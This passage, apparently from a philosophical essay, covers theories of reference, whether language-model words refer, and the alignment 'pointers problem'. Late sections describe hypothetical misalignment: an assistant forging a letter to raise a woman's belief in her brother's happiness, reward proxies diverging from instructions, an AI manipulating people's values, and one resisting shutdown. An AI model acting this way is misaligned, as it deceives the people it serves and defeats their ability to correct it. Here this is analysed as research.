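| "is red" | {strawberry, bowl} | {plum, bowl} |
| "is in" | {(strawberry, bowl)} | {(plum, bowl)} |

Some sentences then come out as follows.

| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation | Value on both |
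|---|---|---|---|
| "A is a strawberry" | the strawberry belongs to {strawberry} | the plum belongs to {plum} | true |
| "B is red" | the plum does not belong to {strawberry, bowl} | the strawberry does not belong to {plum, bowl} | false |
| "A is in C" | (strawberry, bowl) is on the list | (plum, bowl) is on the list | true |
| "Something red is not a strawberry" | the bowl is an instance | the bowl is an instance | true |

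The same holds for every sentence of the language. The swap can be written as a function π, with π(strawberry) = plum, π(plum) = strawberry and π(bowl) = bowl. A name that refers to x on the ordinary interpretation refers to π(x) on the swapped one. A predicate applies to π(x) on the swapped interpretation exactly when it applies to x on the ordinary one, and likewise for pairs. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs too, because their values depend only on those of their parts. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep theirs, because π only rearranges the same three objects.

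Three objects can be reshuffled in 3! = 6 ways, counting the one that leaves everything in place, so this language has six interpretations that agree on every sentence. With ten named objects, there are 3,628,800 such interpretations.

Putnam showed that even if words such as "red" and "touches" keep their correct application to everything people can observe, what words for unobservable things, such as "electron", refer to can still vary. If a theory only has to predict people's sensations correctly, what "cat" and "dog" refer to can vary as well.

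He also drew a stronger conclusion. The swap keeps true sentences true and false ones false, but a freer choice of interpretation can make a mistaken belief true. If someone wrongly believes "B is in C", an interpreter need only let "B" refer to the strawberry and leave the rest alone. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructed the general argument in these steps:

1. The intended interpretation of a language is whichever one makes its speakers' whole theory of the world come true.
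2. Any consistent theory comes true on some interpretation, provided that the world contains enough things.
3. So a consistent theory of everything cannot be false, except about how many things there are.

Lewis found the conclusion incredible and rejected step 1. Putnam did not accept radically indeterminate reference either. As PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains, he meant the argument to show that metaphysical realism, which holds that even an ideal theory might be false, leads to absurdity. He avoided the conclusion himself by denying that people first have a fully working language and then need an interpretation for it. On his view, understanding a language consists in knowing how to verify its sentences, and for someone who understands English it is trivial that "cat" refers to cats.

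### What this means for a trained system

Putnam applied his argument to the theory that the brain is a computer with an internal language. If the brain's understanding of that language consists entirely of a program that deals only with what is inside the computer, nothing yet ties its symbols to any definite set of things outside. A similar problem arises for a network whose training score depends only on whether it marks sentences correctly as true or false. The score is the same under every interpretation that a permutation produces, so it cannot single one out. More sentences would not help, because their truth values would also stay the same.

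The network's states may still have definite referents, because the history of the words or the function of the states might fix them even though the score does not.

The permutation also leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so reinterpreting its symbols won't make it return a plum when someone asks for a strawberry. Learning "red thing of this shape" instead of "strawberry" is a different sort of error, because it changes how the network responds to a plastic strawberry. Attaching each label to a particular picture rules out interpretations that mismatch the two, but the label could still refer to the fruit, its appearance or the labeller's opinion of it.

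The permutation matters in practice when someone takes one piece of a system and uses it elsewhere, because the adjustments that compensate for it work only across the whole language. Suppose an engineer finds an internal state that she takes to mean "rabbit" and builds a second machine to maximise the number of things the state applies to. If the state actually picks out undetached rabbit parts, the first system may compensate in how it counts. The second machine has its own way of counting, and might do as well by fattening rabbits as by breeding them. Equal predictions alone do not guarantee that two models' latent variables translate into each other, though they do under further conditions.

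### Eligible referents and "just more theory"

Putnam argued that appealing to causes does not rule out the swapped interpretation, because a causal theory of reference is just more theory. The strawberry caused people to start using the name "A", and the plum had nothing to do with it. We can add the sentence "A caused people to use the name 'A'" to the language, but the swap reinterprets "caused" along with everything else, so the sentence stays true even when "A" refers to the plum.

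Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. An interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, and making a sentence about the constraint true is not enough. On the swapped interpretation, "A" refers to the plum, but the plum did not cause people to use the name. A causal constraint therefore excludes that interpretation, whatever "caused" means under it.

A sceptic can ask what "cause" refers to in Lewis's reply, and then what the words of the next reply refer to. Lewis granted that the sceptic can always win under those rules. Still, the reply may be correct, and the constraint it describes may be what makes its words refer determinately. Lewis concluded that reference is not wholly a matter of what people stipulate, but he saw why the objection is tempting. Putnam wrote that "we interpret our languages or nothing does", and if stipulation alone settled reference,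 every constraint would be one more thing people say.

His reply seems right, and there is a parallel in engineering. A designer who adds the sentence "'strawberry' refers to the fruit" to a system's training text gives the system more text to fit. If she instead makes the training reward depend on what is inside the fruit, the reward constrains the system whether or not the system has any sentence about that constraint.

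Lewis's own constraint comes from the things that words might refer to. Most classes of things are miscellaneous, but a few reflect real similarities in nature, and these are more *eligible* to be meant. For Lewis, eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. Even grue things are far more eligible than the countless classes with no unity at all. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, he measured a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms, with a shorter definition meaning greater naturalness. Physics supplies those terms, such as mass and charge. The best interpretation balances making what people say true with giving their words eligible referents.

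If an interpretation swaps one strawberry with one plum, "strawberry" applies to all strawberries but one, and to a single plum. That class takes longer to define than the class of strawberries. An interpretation that swaps all cats with all dogs is harder to rule out, since "cat" would then refer to dogs, which are an ordinary class. But "weighs less than five kilos" would have to apply to each dog whose cat counterpart weighs less than five kilos. Because an interpretation can give one predicate an ordinary referent and another a contrived one, Lewis judged interpretations by the eligibility of all their referents together.

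Eligibility is less helpful to Quine's linguist. Lewis remarked in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, and he was content with some indeterminacy. Lewis's answer also requires two metaphysical assumptions, which van Fraassen (1997) stated in *Putnam's Paradox*: classes must be real, and reality itself must divide them into the natural and the arbitrary.

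### The most reasonable interpretation

Lewis thought it would have been better to start with people's thoughts and go on to their language. Interpretationists do this. On their view, the correct assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings is the one that makes best sense of the person as a whole. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, without knowing either in advance. Stalnaker notes in *Lewis on Intentionality* that Lewis's earliest discussion of these issues, in 1974, began as a response to Davidson. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent, and he applied this to machines as well as people.

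One account of "best sense" is Neil Wilson's principle of charity, cited by Quine, under which an interpreter chooses the referent that makes as many of the speaker's statements true as possible. This version can't favor the ordinary interpretation over the permuted one, because both make exactly the same number of statements true.

In later work, the philosopher Robbie Williams instead looks for the interpretation that makes the speaker most reasonable, meaning that she believes what her evidence supports and does what she has reason to do. This handles the swap better, because on the swapped interpretation a woman who looks at the strawberry and says "A is a strawberry" would be forming a belief about a plum she may not have seen. It also handles grue, because a person who has seen only green emeralds and concludes that the next will be blue is reasoning badly.

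Interpretation still depends on naturalness, because an interpreter who calls the inference to "green" good and the inference to "grue" bad needs a standard that already favours green. Williams (2007) had earlier argued that the preference for eligible referents is part of the ordinary preference for simple theories, if simplicity is a matter of short definitions in natural terms, as Lewis thought. An interpretation is a theory about a speaker, and a good theory is simple as well as accurate. Williams also described conditions under which Lewis's answer fails, using an argument for indeterminate reference that does not rely on permutations.

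The method can be too generous when applied to a machine. An interpreter who assumes that a classifier is reasonable by human standards will credit it with the concept "strawberry", since that is what a sensible person would have learned from the pictures. But its designers need to find out whether it learned what a sensible person would. If it still accepts plastic fruit after being shown the fruit cut open, the interpretation that makes it most reasonable may be that its concept never referred to strawberries.

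### When simplicity favours the natural concept

In machine learning, a preference for short descriptions can favour green over grue. A learner can give each hypothesis h a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length in bits of the shortest description of h in the learner's encoding. Suppose "green" and "blue" are basic terms that take 3 bits each, and the test for the date takes 7. Then "green" takes 3 bits and "grue" takes 3 + 3 + 7 = 13, so the learner starts with odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of green. The emeralds examined before *t* don't change those odds, because both hypotheses predict them equally well, so what the learner expects after *t* depends on the prior.

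Goodman's reversal applies here too. A machine whose basic terms are "grue" and "bleen" starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of grue, and observing the same emeralds doesn't change those odds either. Both learners prefer simple hypotheses. Lewis avoids the reversal by measuring the simplicity of every definition in the terms of physics, but a machine measures it in whatever terms it has.

The two measures agree if translation between them is cheap enough. Let N be the language of natural properties and M the machine's encoding, and suppose that no definition's length differs between them by more than c bits. If green is shorter than grue in N by more than 2c bits, then

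L_M(green) ≤ L_N(green) + c < L_N(grue) − c ≤ L_M(grue),

and the machine prefers green too. In the example, c is at least 10 and the gap is only 10, so there is no guarantee. A standard theorem says that for any two general-purpose programming languages there is some finite c, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. But the theorem sets no upper limit on c that holds for all pairs of languages, and the hypotheses a designer cares about may differ by much less.

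A machine can also come to favour natural properties through its experience. If one property helps to predict colour, taste, growth and decay, a learner that has to predict all of these can store a long definition of the property once and easily reuse it. A learner that only has to reproduce labels on pictures gains less from storing that definition.

A system that agreed perfectly with Lewis's measure of naturalness might still disagree with people about which concepts are natural. Defining "strawberry" in terms of mass and charge would take a very long definition, yet people find the concept natural because of their eyes, their appetites and the language they grew up with. Psychologists who use code lengths to predict which concepts people find easy have to choose a code that suits people. In the code of a machine that starts from pixels, "red patch with this outline" may be shorter than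 anything about fruit. If the machine has a sensor on the labeller's button, "button pressed" is a single input. A system trained on human writing has an encoding much closer to ours, in which "strawberry" is short because people often write about strawberries. But people also often write about what other people think, so "what the labeller would call a strawberry" may be short as well.

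## Whether the words of language models refer

Language models are networks trained to predict how a text continues, and they learn the word "strawberry" from human writing. If the word refers to strawberries when a model uses it, designers might be able to state goals in plain English and rely on the words to pick out the right things. A survey by Millière and a co-author (2026) traces many disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The dispute over whether their words refer fits this pattern, because the answer depends largely on which theory of reference one accepts.

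### The octopus and the dictionary

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that the words of language models do not refer. They imagine an octopus that eavesdrops on a conversation between two people on land until it can use their words correctly. In Piantadosi and Hill's retelling (*Meaning without reference in large language models*, 2022), the octopus has no access to the things the people talk about. If it suddenly had to work out which object was a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" would not help. Nor would knowing which words tend to appear near "coconut", because it has never encountered the things those words refer to. A model trained only on text is in the same position, because text supplies only the shapes and order of words, which Bender and Koller call form. They conclude that nobody can learn meaning from form alone.

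Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry in 1990 about programs that manipulate symbols by rule. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) recount his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of shapes the learner looks up leads only to more strings of shapes, never to a thing in the world.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller only assume that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" although nobody can point to its referent, and they can think about a perpetual motion machine, which cannot exist. A postage stamp could be a piece of clear glass, a radio tag inside the envelope or, among intelligent ants, a pheromone. Nobody who knows the term has considered all of these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill infer that reference cannot determine the concept. They think most of a concept's meaning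 comes from its *conceptual role*, the way it relates to other concepts. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards were introduced, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

A model can learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite work in physics that reconstructed the geometry of a multidimensional system from a record of only one dimension. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not for others.

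Their reply is convincing against the claim that text-trained models capture no meaning at all, but less convincing about reference. The stamp example shows that people can use a term without having surveyed its extension, but the term may still have one. Conceptual roles can also match when referents differ, since a speaker on Twin Earth draws the same inferences from "water" as a speaker on Earth. And someone who asks a machine for a strawberry needs the word to refer to the fruit she wants.

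### The ants and the text message

Mandelkern and Linzen question a different assumption, that a model's input is only form. They argue from a contrast between two cases. In the first, ants at a picnic wander through the sand and happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, the misinformed logic student from their example about Peano, texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, whereas Luke has said something false about Peano.

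1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. His beliefs and experiences do not explain this. His one substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.
3. What explains it is the word's *natural history*. Luke read a sentence from a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano.
4. A language model trained on that sentence has taken in a word with the same natural history.
5. So if the model belongs to that linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

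One might object to the second step that Luke can at least work out that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that if Peano's and Gödel's contemporaries had called both men "Georg Kreisel", and later generations had renamed them, Luke would still be referring to Peano.

The main uncertainty is in the fifth step, which Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to settle. They consider the suggestion that members of a linguistic community must draw the right inferences from a word. A language model should have no special difficulty with this, since it works with connections between words. A requirement that speakers intend to use words as others do is harder to assess. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this intention could be implicit, as it is in a small child who uses names successfully but could not explain what a linguistic community is. They leave open whether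 models have even an implicit intention.

They also describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for sending and receiving text. If he gradually learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to converse normally, most people would accept that his words referred to the outside world. His case suggests that isolation from the world does not prevent reference, but it does not show that models can refer, because Izzy is a human being with a mind.

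Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say. Bender and Koller mainly claim that a model cannot learn the relation between words and things from form, while Mandelkern and Linzen claim that words can have that relation whether or not the model has learned it. Putnam could not have picked out an elm, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. Likewise, an octopus that could not find the coconut might still have been sending messages about coconuts.

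### Water, oxygen and the last link in the chain

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replies that natural history does not in general explain what a word refers to. He relies on the view that "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?", and that a good answer cites something that makes the difference. The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ on Earth, because H₂O played a part in that history and XYZ did not. But the history also leads back to oxygen, since every sample of water that people have named, drunk or described contained it, so it does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

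Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure H₂O. But chemists also use "water" for what they drink, and their usage varies even in the laboratory. A chemist topping up a warm-water bath will accept the normal mixture of isotopes, while one running an isotope-sensitive experiment may not. Explaining which of these uses everyone else defers to would require facts about what speakers believe or intend, which the appeal to natural history was supposed to avoid.

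This is a form of the qua problem, a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to explain reference by causal history alone. It is less serious for the argument about language models, which requires only that a model inherit reference from the people whose text it learned from. Those people already refer to water and not to oxygen when they write "water", whether an intention, a description or something about the molecule makes this possible.

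Ostertag's other point, about that inheritance, is stronger. If Kripke was right that each new user must intend to keep a name's reference, a model without that intention breaks the chain. Ostertag doubts that models have such intentions, but he grants that their words could in principle refer if they did, or if reference turned out not to require deference to other speakers.

### Copies and newly coined names

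A photocopy of a letter about Peano is about Peano, although the photocopier intends nothing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the idea, which they call *bibliotechnism*, that language models, like photocopiers, transmit information without creating new content. An obvious objection is that models write sentences that nobody has written before. They answer that new text can inherit its meaning too. A model copies individual words from its training text and combines them in ways that are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. On this account, its words can refer even if the model does not belong to any linguistic community.

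New names are a harder test. Suppose a grower describes an unnamed strawberry plant in her greenhouse and asks a model to name it. The model suggests "Ferrin" and adds, "Ferrin needs more shade." Nobody had used "Ferrin" for the plant, so the word has no earlier reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald point out that such cases would make sense if models had attitudes of their own and were not just technologies for passing on text.

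Bibliotechnism has a partial answer. The grower's phrase "the plant in my greenhouse" already refers, and a name can get its referent from a description, as "Neptune" did. But something has to attach the name to the description, and the grower's intention can do this if she adopts "Ferrin". If a model working unattended coins a name in notes that nobody else reads, no person has attached the name to anything, so either the model has done so or the name does not refer.

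### Do only people refer?

*On the referential capacity of language models*, by Baggio and Murphy, makes a more basic objection to externalism. Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of language users, and they hold that people, not words, refer. Externalist theories work best for names and for natural-kind terms like "water". It is much less clear what "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" would trace back to, though Baggio and Murphy think they would trace back to concepts, not things in the world. Words such as "here" and "us" also depend on a speaker's situation and intentions, and a language model has no obvious location for "here" to pick out.

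Some of their objections are weaker than others. They note that models process text in fragments, such as "motion" and "lessness" for "motionlessness", which may not be the kinds of expression that have histories of use. But a printed name can refer even though the pieces of type used to print it refer to nothing. They also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences, and they think it obvious that even perfect fluency in such a model would have no philosophical significance. An externalist can agree, because the ants' marks have no history of referential use.

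Baggio and Murphy's point about scope is harder to answer, because an argument built on the name "Peano" does not automatically extend to every word. Yet they also want to be able to call a model's statements false. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, they do not want its falsity to depend on how each reader interprets the sentence. So they suggest that a model's text can be *about* whatever it would be about if a human had written it, even though the model cannot refer. For someone checking a biography of Peano, this kind of aboutness is nearly as useful as reference.

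Training on text therefore doesn't seem to make reference impossible, at least for names and natural-kind words. Whether a model's words actually refer depends on whether the model has a thin sort of intention or whether text can carry reference without one. The photocopier example gives some reason to think text can do so for words with an established human use, though not for names the model coins in private.

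### What the internal states are about

Even if a model's words get their referents from English, the model's internal states might be about something else, or about nothing. A language model represents pieces of text as vectors (lists of numbers) and computes with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate Harnad's worry as the *vector grounding problem*, the problem of how these vectors could be about things in the world independently of anyone's interpretation. They found that researchers use "grounding" for links to perception and movement, links between words, common ground between speakers, and links to a body of knowledge, but they argue that the problem concerns *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and what it represents.

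A later post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, gives two conditions for this connection. The state must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long causal chain, and some process must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. A model's states can meet the first condition through training text, because the people who wrote it live in the world. They can meet the second through fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, when it rewards accurate answers. If a state survives this training because it helps the model answer questions about uranium correctly, it has the function of carrying information about uranium.

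On this account, a model does not need a camera or a robot body for its words to refer, and having one is not enough. For example, a model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training selected for more.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that this account extends a theory made for animals too far. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, whereas a language model succeeds if human raters approve of what it writes. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world derives from that of the raters.

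Borrowing is not a defect in itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people know about quarks and ancient cities only through instruments, books and other people's reports. But the objection exposes a weakness in the argument from fine-tuning. A rater who believes something false about uranium will reward a model for repeating it, so training may select for tracking what raters believe, as with the strawberry labeller. The argument is more convincing for robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss in their post. Training these models links perception and action to success, so it can favour states that help to bring about a physical result.

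Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that the contents of a model's states may be partly or fully "alien". Training selects for features that help the model predict text and get reward, and these need not match human concepts, even though humans wrote the text. A model's word "strawberry" could then refer to strawberries because the English word does, while the state that produces the word tracks a somewhat different class of things.

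### Dictionaries without translations

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, looks for evidence of reference in the structure of the vectors. Researchers can build a bilingual dictionary from separate English and German texts without any example translations. A model trained on each language gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. The two arrangements of vectors have similar shapes, so a program can search for a way to lay one over the other and then take each word's nearest neighbour in the other language as its translation. The first successful methods used two competing networks. One produces imitations of real samples and the other is trained to detect them, until the imitations are indistinguishable from the real samples.

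Distances alone can determine which English word matches which German point. Suppose that "dog" and "cat" are 2 units apart in the English arrangement, "dog" and "Monday" are 4 apart, and "cat" and "Monday" are 5 apart. The German arrangement has three points whose distances are also 2, 4 and 5. There are six ways to pair the English words with the German points, but only one preserves all the distances. Putnam's permutations kept every sentence true by reinterpreting relations along with names. Here distance is a fixed relation, so the other five pairings fail. Søgaard uses this fixed measure of distance to answer the objection that structural similarities are trivially easy to find.

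He then argues that if models learned only how words relate to one another, dictionary extraction would be impossible, so they must have learned more. The first premise is doubtful because the procedure uses only relations among words, and Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result as evidence that models learn conceptual roles. A dictionary also links words only to other words. Giving Harnad's learner a matching German dictionary would provide more words to look up but no contact with things.

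Mapping words to images comes closer to reference. Søgaard reports work that aligned language models with vision models using very little supervision. He calls the ability to map words to another representation of the world *weak* referential semantics, and a connection to the world itself *strong*. He reasonably claims empirical support only for the weak kind.

Søgaard also argues against explaining reference by history alone. Suppose a model already converses so well that fine-tuning changes none of its parameters. Anyone who thinks only fine-tuned chatbots refer must say the model refers after fine-tuning, while an identical copy made beforehand does not. Søgaard finds this absurd, but externalists already accept a similar view about Earth and Twin Earth, that identical doubles can use the same word to refer to different things.

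Another of Søgaard's examples is a more serious problem for Lederman and Mahowald. A model could train on a vast amount of text and learn only that a capital letter often follows a full stop, yet it would have the same connection to human language as a model that learned a great deal. Lederman and Mahowald's requirement that a model be sensitive to what makes text intelligible would exclude it, but this adds a condition on the model's internal workings. Søgaard himself thinks that communicative chains more naturally fix the reference of names, and that internal structure more naturally fixes the reference of colour words.

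### What a written instruction can point at

The words in a designer's instruction are her own, so they can refer even if the model's words don't. Suppose a gardener who cannot tell elms from beeches tells a robot, "Water the elms." Because she defers to people who know trees about what "elm" means, her instruction refers to elms, including those she would misidentify. If she had instead listed the features she thinks elms have, the list would have contained her mistakes. For example, if she wrongly thought that elms were the trees with smooth grey bark, her list would have described beeches.

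Longer specifications can work the same way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a document about how they should behave, which it calls a constitution. People writing such a document can ask for honesty without defining it. If "honest" has its ordinary meaning, the word applies to cases they never considered, and one of their own examples could even turn out to be wrong.

Ethical words may benefit less from deference than "elm" does. Botanists can examine a tree, and other people generally accept their verdict, but it is less clear who the experts on harm or fairness are. Baggio and Murphy's doubt about "democracy" also applies here. If "fair" traces back only to people's concepts, deferring leads to those concepts, and there may be no hidden nature of fairness for research to uncover. Communities also use these words differently. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model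 trained on many communities' writing may belong to all of them, which could leave the reference of its words indeterminate. They add that human speakers have this problem on a smaller scale. A specification can reduce the uncertainty by stating whose usage it follows or what the instruction is for.

A system trained to follow an instruction may not pursue what the instruction refers to. Suppose the gardener trains the robot to water the elms by inspecting the garden each evening and rewarding it for watering the right trees. She can reward it only for watering trees she thinks are elms.

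| Tree | What the gardener thinks it is | Does "Water the elms" cover it? | Do her marks reward watering it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm by the pond | elm | yes | yes |
| Beech by the gate | elm | no | yes |
| Elm behind the shed | beech | yes | no |

Deference lets the gardener ask for something she cannot recognise, but it does not help her check whether she got it. The robot might know more about trees than she does but, like the delivery robot that recognised plastic strawberries, it could correctly call the tree by the gate a beech and water it anyway.

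A botanist could do the marking instead, which would bring the marks closer to the instruction. Another precaution is to test how the robot responds to correction. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whose view Søgaard discusses, makes responding to correction a condition of sharing people's concepts. If a chatbot learns that experts do not count certain things as elms, it must be disposed to stop representing them as elms. To apply the same idea to the robot's goal, a botanist could tell the robot, but not the gardener, that the tree by the gate is a beech. If the robot then calls the tree a beech, its use of the word responds to expert correction. To learn about its goal, someone has to check whether it also stops watering the tree while the gardener is still giving it marks for doing so.

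## Values that depend on things in a person's own model of the world

The gardener in the elm example could ask for trees she did not recognise, because a botanist can examine a tree and say what it is. Many things people care about are harder to check. A woman who wants her brother to be happy infers his happiness from his letters and never observes it, so it is a latent variable in her world model. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the post that Demski's commentary discusses, John Wentworth argued that most human values depend on such variables. To serve those values, an AI system needs to know what, if anything, the variables correspond to in the world or in its own world model. Wentworth's pointers problem is the task of finding this out and of saying what "correspond" means.

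### Utility over things nobody observes

Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner who picks the action *a* that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A = a)].

X stands for all the variables in her world model, such as her brother's happiness, the weather and the letter on the table. The utility function u assigns a number to each way those variables could turn out, with higher numbers for worlds she would like better. A is her action, and do(A = a) means that she sets it to *a* and works out what that would cause, without treating the choice as evidence about its causes. E is an average over everything she thinks might be the case, weighted by the probabilities in her model.

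She doesn't need to calculate u for a whole world to use this rule. Suppose that u is the sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + …, where Xᵢ is the happiness of person *i*, and that her decision affects only person 3. She can then compare f(X₃) under each option and ignore the other terms. Wentworth uses this to explain how people can value the happiness of strangers whom they will never meet or even think about. Their values depend on these strangers' happiness, but they rarely need to estimate it to make a decision.

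### Why the person's estimate cannot replace the variable

Suppose the woman gives her brother an even chance of being happy. She believes that he writes cheerful letters nine times in ten when he is happy and one time in ten when he isn't. After a cheerful letter, she puts the probability that he is happy at

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Suppose a woman wants her brother to be happy, and let u be 1 if he is happy and 0 otherwise. An assistant that tries to raise her estimate of u can forge a cheerful letter from him, and her estimate will rise from 0.5 to 0.9. But if she calculated the expected utility of forging the letter, she would get 0.5, the same as for doing nothing, because a forged letter has no effect on her brother.

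An AI can go wrong in this way without any forgery. In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows a person pictures from various possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote area. The AI doesn't know that this matters, so it doesn't point it out, and she ranks that world equal to a peaceful one. In a few other worlds she notices mass graves, mostly in pictures of news broadcasts, and ranks those worlds low, so the AI concludes that she wants killings to stay out of the news.

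A designer might instead have the AI describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. That would work if she could foresee all their effects, but she lacks the time and mental capacity, and her world model may be too inaccurate. Some actions may not fit into it at all, just as genetic engineering might not have fit into a premodern thinker's picture of the world.

Her past choices don't settle what she values either. For any observation *o* and action *a*, define a second utility function

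v(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, do(A = a)],

which is the utility she would expect after taking the action and seeing the observation. Averaging v over the observations she might make gives exactly the expected utility she started with. Someone who cared only about observations and actions, and valued them according to v, would therefore make the same choices as someone who cared about the brother. If she refuses to forge letters, an observer can put it down to love for her brother or to a dislike of forged letters. Her choices reveal even less about strangers whom nothing she does will affect.

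### Why the physical world cannot replace it either

If the AI aimed at the actual state of the world instead, someone would still have to find the brother and his happiness in a physical description, as with the strawberry, since people cared about their brothers long before anyone had heard of a quantum field. Wentworth compares an AI that lacks this information to one that tries to learn to imitate grep, a program for searching text, without access to any text.

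Some variables in a person's world model probably correspond to something in the world. Trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different world model could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one. Other variables correspond to nothing, as in Wentworth's example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Ghosts don't exist, but she wants them to actually be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are.

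If the AI uses the person's world model, it inherits her mistakes and predicts badly, but a better model may lack the variables that her utility function takes as inputs, a problem called ontology mismatch. Improving the AI's model doesn't remove the mismatch, because the variables belong to the person's model, which the designers didn't choose. The mismatch also complicates the genocide case, because calling her ranking mistaken assumes that her utility has a true value that her estimate missed. A solution to the pointers problem would have to explain what that value is.

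### De Blanc's corridor

An agent can run into the same difficulty when its own world model improves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that believes in classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. If its designers give it a quantum model, which may contain no atoms, it no longer has a clear way to tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent could avoid it by having goals only about its own sensor readings, since these don't change with the model, but de Blanc rejects that option because designers care about the environment itself.

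His solution is to translate the goal. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model, and let φ map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new utility function, U ∘ φ, assigns each new state the average of U over that distribution.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction. An agent should be able to predict the result of a step in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, taking the step there and translating the result back. The same should work starting from the old model, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. A computer searches for the φ and ψ that make all these predictions as accurate as possible.

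He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search, including tiny rounding errors, was as follows.

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
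|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying them by the table gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. The result is less satisfying when the agent wanted to stand on the second square. Its old utilities of (0, 1, 0, 0) become (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the middle of the corridor is now worth about half as much as the second square, although nobody chose that value.

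De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. It also selects the best map available, however bad. If an agent's goal concerned ghosts, it might choose whatever in the new model behaved most like a ghost.

### Five problems that people run together

Demski's *The Pointers Problem* (2021) separates ontology mismatch, which he takes to be Wentworth's main subject, from four problems that people often discuss under the same name.

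- *Amplified values.* People cannot evaluate options well enough for an AI simply to optimise their verdicts, so someone has to say what a better evaluation by the same person would be.
- *Compressed pointers.* Nobody can write out human values in full. Designers need a small amount of information that gets a system to learn them, such as the goal of cooperating with people whatever their values turn out to be.
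- *Identifiability.* Different values can fit the same behaviour, however much of it the AI observes.
- *Ontology mismatch.* Even a perfect description of someone's values may use variables that the AI's world model lacks.
- *Manipulation.* An AI that is still learning what people value may have an incentive to change their values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Proposals for amplifying values include asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and having AI systems debate an option in front of a human judge. In a comment, Wentworth adds that people never evaluate their whole utility function, only fairly simple differences between options. He thinks amplification has to help people compare options that differ in more complicated ways.

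Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that a person's behavior does not single out her values, even given a preference for simple explanations. Someone who always chooses the best option by her own values behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite values and always chooses the worst. Some theorems in decision theory recover a unique utility function from choices, but they assume far more choices than anyone makes. Leonard Savage's theorem requires a person's preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including many nonsensical ones.

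Manipulation would remain a problem even if all the others were solved. A designer could tell the AI to serve a person's current values, so that it would gain nothing by changing them, but then its goal would change whenever her values did. If it served the values she had when she switched it on, its goal would be stable, but it might resist if she later changed her mind and tried to switch it off. Demski also considers an AI that plans as if it had no power to influence its creator, Sally. If Sally and Ben were equally easy to persuade and heard the same announcement from the AI, it would plan for Ben to be persuaded and Sally not to be, and its plan would fail because both would react the same way.

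### Depression from both sides

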